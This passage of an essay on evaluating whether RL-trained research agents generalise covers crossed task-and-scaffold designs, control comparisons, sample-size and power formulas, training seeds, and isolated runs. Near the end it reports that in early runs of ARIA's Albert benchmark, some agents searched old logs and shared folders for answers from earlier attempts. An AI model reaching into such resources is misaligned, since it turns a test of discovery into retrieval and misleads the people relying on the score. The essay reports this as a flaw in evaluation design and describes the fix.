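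They also scored three reduced versions of their method on the final tasks of the other benchmark. This is harmless if the design was already settled, but those 50 tasks can't give an unbiased score for any later version shaped by the results. The hypothetical team should settle its training recipe, checkpoint rule and analysis first, then use the final set once, because choosing a version by its test score inflates that score.

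### Crossing tasks with scaffolds

Testing new families in the old scaffold and new scaffolds on the old families isn't enough. Suppose training produces these gains over the base model, in percentage points:

| | Training scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks from training families | 25 | 20 |
| Tasks from new families | 20 | 0 |

Each change alone reduces the gain by five points, so two separate tests would both find a substantial gain of 20. If the reductions added up, the gain with both changes would be 15. It is zero, so the interaction is 0 − 15 = −15 points. Perhaps the agent can handle an unfamiliar scaffold only when the task is routine. The team's claim is about the bottom-right cell, and only a crossed design includes that cell.

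Every scaffold has to run the same tasks, because if a scaffold appears on only one benchmark, nobody can separate its general effect from its fit to that benchmark (*Agent Evaluation Reliability*, 2026). The fit can be the larger effect. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which measured safety instead of research skill, found that the interaction between scaffold and benchmark was about 3.2 times as large as the scaffold's main effect.

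The team should use at least two new scaffolds, because a single one may happen to suit the trained model, and it should know how they differ. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) gives six research agents the same code editor, experiment runner and limit of 100 experiments, so that only the search strategy varies. Changing the search strategy tests something different from changing the format of tool calls, so the team could include one scaffold of each kind.

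The scaffold's files need checking too. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) cites a report that one of the four scaffolds supplied with τ-bench, a customer service test, loads worked examples that overlap with the test tasks.

### Controls

Several explanations can produce the same gain, and each needs its own comparison.

| Comparison | Rival explanation it removes |
|---|---|
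| Base model in the same scaffold | The model could already do this, or the scaffold does the work |
| SFT on the same material | Seeing good solutions was enough, and RL added nothing |
| Training on format and tool use alone | The agent only learned to make valid calls and submit valid files |
| Equal test-time compute | The agent only works longer or tries more often |
| A grader not used in training | The agent only learned what one grader rewards |

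The SFT comparison works best if the recorded solutions are the model's own successful attempts at the training tasks. A stronger model's solutions would add that model's knowledge. SandMLE's SFT models imitated Claude and trained on different tasks from its RL models, so the gap between them combines the effects of training method and training data.

For the format control, the team trains another copy of the base model on the same tasks for the same number of steps, but rewards only valid actions and a file the grader can score, whatever its quality. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), RL on one set of mathematics problems raised strict accuracy on another set by 13 points but accuracy under lenient marking by only three, so most of what transferred was the answer format. Format matters even more for agents that use tools because, as *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement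 Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) notes, a badly written search request never reaches the search engine.

Training may improve a model even without rewards. In *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* (2026), a small model that operates graphical interfaces gained 29.0 points on one measure from training without rewards, while a larger one gained 2.0. If the base model is small, a copy trained on random rewards, as in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, would therefore be a useful extra control.

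The trained agent and the base model may use very different amounts of compute even under the same limit. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), a report on training an open model, the agent's score on held-out tasks rose during RL while its average run grew from about 14,000 to 16,500 tokens. Rodionov similarly acknowledges that the better scores from a changed prompt could come from extra inference. To test for this, the team could keep prompting the base model to improve its work until it has used as many tokens and GPU-hours as the trained agent. If the base model then scores as well, the trained agent has learned persistence, which is useful but much cheaper to get from a scaffold.

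The new grader should be of a different kind from the one used in training. For instance, if training used a model judge, the test could use blinded experts. The new grader also needs checking, as Faraday's judge did.

Two further tests check the procedure itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compares a model with itself, where the true difference is zero, and also tests changes known to have an effect. The team could do the same by entering the base model twice under different names, along with a clearly stronger model. If the analysis finds a gain between the two identical entries or misses the stronger model's gain, it isn't ready for the final set.

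None of these comparisons fully removes contamination, so the team also needs new tasks.

### How many tasks

The team expects success to rise from p₁ = 15% to p₂ = 30%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise that large (80% power), and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if training has no effect. If the two models attempt separate sets of tasks, the number needed in each set is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

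= 7.84 × (0.1275 + 0.21) / 0.0225 ≈ 118,

or about 120 tasks per arm. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With only 22 tasks per arm, as many as MLE-bench-Lite has, the same test could reliably detect a rise from 15% to about 52%, but not much less.

This assumes that the tasks are independent, which tasks from the same family usually aren't. An agent that knows how to fine-tune an image network will probably do well on all the photograph tasks. Let m be the number of tasks per family and ρ the correlation between results within a family, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they all succeed or fail together. The n tasks then carry as much information as

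n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. For 60 tasks in 12 families of five, with ρ = 0.3, that is 60 / 2.2, or about 27. Adding more tasks to the same families soon stops helping. Even with thousands of tasks, 12 families could never be worth more than 12 / 0.3 = 40 independent tasks, so the team needs more families.

The correlation between related tasks varies too much to guess. *OpenGameEval* (2026), a test of agents that program games, found almost none among tasks set in the same place. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test, so the questions carried about a ninth of the information that the same number of unrelated questions would. The team can estimate the correlation roughly from the development set. For the final analysis, it can treat the family as the unit when calculating error ranges,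 as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) do in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Their data cover 228 software tasks but only 79 families.

### Pairing, repeated runs and training seeds

Both models should attempt the same tasks, because a paired test then removes much of the variation in difficulty. For pass-or-fail results, McNemar's test compares the number of tasks that only the trained model solved with the number that only the base model solved, and ignores the rest. Suppose 20% of the tasks are solved only by the trained model and 5% only by the base model. The net gain is still 15 points, but about 80 shared tasks are enough to detect it, instead of two sets of 118. If the models' results were unrelated, pairing would only remove the need for a second set of tasks.

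Pairing results by task doesn't make up for having too few tasks. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), three agents produced acceptable work 9.5%, 9.5% and 21.4% of the time, but a paired test on the 70 tasks they shared detected no difference between them.

Task families still matter after pairing, but the correlation to account for is now between gains on tasks in the same family, not between scores. If that correlation is again 0.3, a test that would need 80 independent tasks needs about 175 tasks in 35 families of five, or 104 tasks in 52 families of two. The second option needs fewer runs but more families, and writing a new family is probably harder than adding a task to an existing one.

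Running each task several times reduces the noise in each result. Miller gives the variance of a paired difference over n tasks as

(ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / n,

where K is the number of runs per task, σ_A² and σ_B² measure how much each model's results vary between runs of the same task, and ω² measures how much the true gain varies from task to task. More runs shrink only the last two terms in the brackets. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one run to ten lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. No number of further runs could bring it below about 6.6.

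The evidence is mixed on how much repeated runs help in practice. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) finds that variation between runs usually exceeds variation between questions in paired comparisons. On a coding test with 164 questions, pairing results by question and averaging over runs together cut the difference needed for significance from 11 points to between two and four. But in Nguyen and Fithian's data, all of an AI's runs on a task had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent under a standard model, so many of the extra runs added little. The software tasks range from very short to very long, and many were probably far too easy or far too hard for a given AI. A pilot with a few runs of each development task would show which pattern applies to the team's own agents.

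Setting the temperature to zero, as in the SandMLE tests, is a poor substitute for repeated runs. Miller warns that it changes the model's behaviour and can turn variation between runs into variation between tasks. Averaging over repeated runs reduces only the variation between runs.

The team has to repeat the training with different random seeds to find out whether it would work again. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to RL training, reports a standard deviation of about five points between seeds. With that spread, a team comparing two training methods needs 16 seeds per method to detect a 5-point difference and about 99 to detect a 2-point one. The spread varies widely between studies. In *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026), three runs of one method with different seeds scored between 68.4% and 83.2% on the same test, while the deep research agents in *DAGent* (2026) had standard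 deviations below 1.6 points.

For the hypothetical 15-point gain, the formula gives two seeds per method, but four would be more sensible because two results give a poor estimate of the spread. If the standard deviation is five points, four seeds could detect a difference of about ten points between full training and the format control. The team may need many more if most of the gain comes from learning the format.

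Four seeds of each of the three trained versions (full RL, SFT and format only), plus four runs of the base model, make 16 attempts per task. On 104 tasks in three scaffolds, that is 4,992 attempts, not counting any tasks from familiar families. At one hour each, as in Faraday's tests, they would take 208 days on one machine. At 24 hours each, as in MLE-bench, they would take nearly 14 years. Short tasks make a proper test practical, but they support a narrower claim.

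Even this design would estimate the interaction only roughly. The interaction combines four gains, so its standard error is about twice that of a single gain if their errors are independent. A study just large enough to detect a gain of 15 points could reliably detect only interactions of about 30 points or more. The team should therefore specify in advance that the gain in the bottom-right cell is its main result, and use the interaction to help explain why that gain is large or small.

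### Isolated runs and private tasks

These calculations assume that one run can't learn from another. That assumption failed when the UK research funding agency ARIA built Albert, an agent that experiments in simulated worlds with invented scientific laws. *An AI Scientist Benchmark* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) reports that in early runs, some agents searched old logs and shared folders for evidence from previous attempts. An agent that finds the answer there isn't being dishonest unless the rules forbid it, but its score no longer measures discovery. ARIA then isolated the runs and restricted their memory.

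The hypothetical team should start each run in a fresh container, with no access to earlier files, the grader or the other agents' work. Rodionov's setup keeps the agent and the environment in separate containers and lets the agent's container reach only the internet addresses its language model needs. If the team wants to study memory, it should do so in a separate condition. ARIA did this in another experiment, where agents could pass on general strategies but not specific answers.

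ARIA also keeps the details of its worlds private so that they don't enter later training data. Since the worlds' laws are invented, an agent can't recall them from a textbook. The reported score uses each model's best of three runs in each world, but a test of generalisation should report the average.

Outside organisations can hold the tasks instead. In July 2026, NIST launched a programme that tests models on data their developers can't see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Researchers can contribute datasets and tasks to the programme. Keeping the tasks with an outside organisation protects them and prevents developers from choosing a checkpoint by its test score, provided developers can't submit many versions and see every result.

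### Matching the claim to the evidence

Few teams have the resources for every part of this design, and many claims don't need all of it. The table lists the minimum evidence needed to support each claim.

| Claim | Least evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The trained agent does better on this benchmark | The base model on the same tasks in the same scaffold, with several runs of each and no selection on test scores |
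| This training method helps with more tasks of the same kind | New tasks from the training families, a final set opened once and several training seeds |
| It helps with new kinds of task | Whole families held out, with enough families to detect the expected gain and an error range that treats the family as the unit |
| It helps in new scaffolds | The same tasks in at least two scaffolds absent from training, with the base model's score in each |
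| It helps with new kinds of task in new scaffolds | New families crossed with new scaffolds, and a clear gain where both are new |
| It makes the agent better at research, beyond finishing more runs | A clear gain over the format control at equal compute, confirmed by a grader not used in training |
| It helps with problems whose solutions the model has never seen | The same comparisons on private or newly written tasks, in isolated runs |
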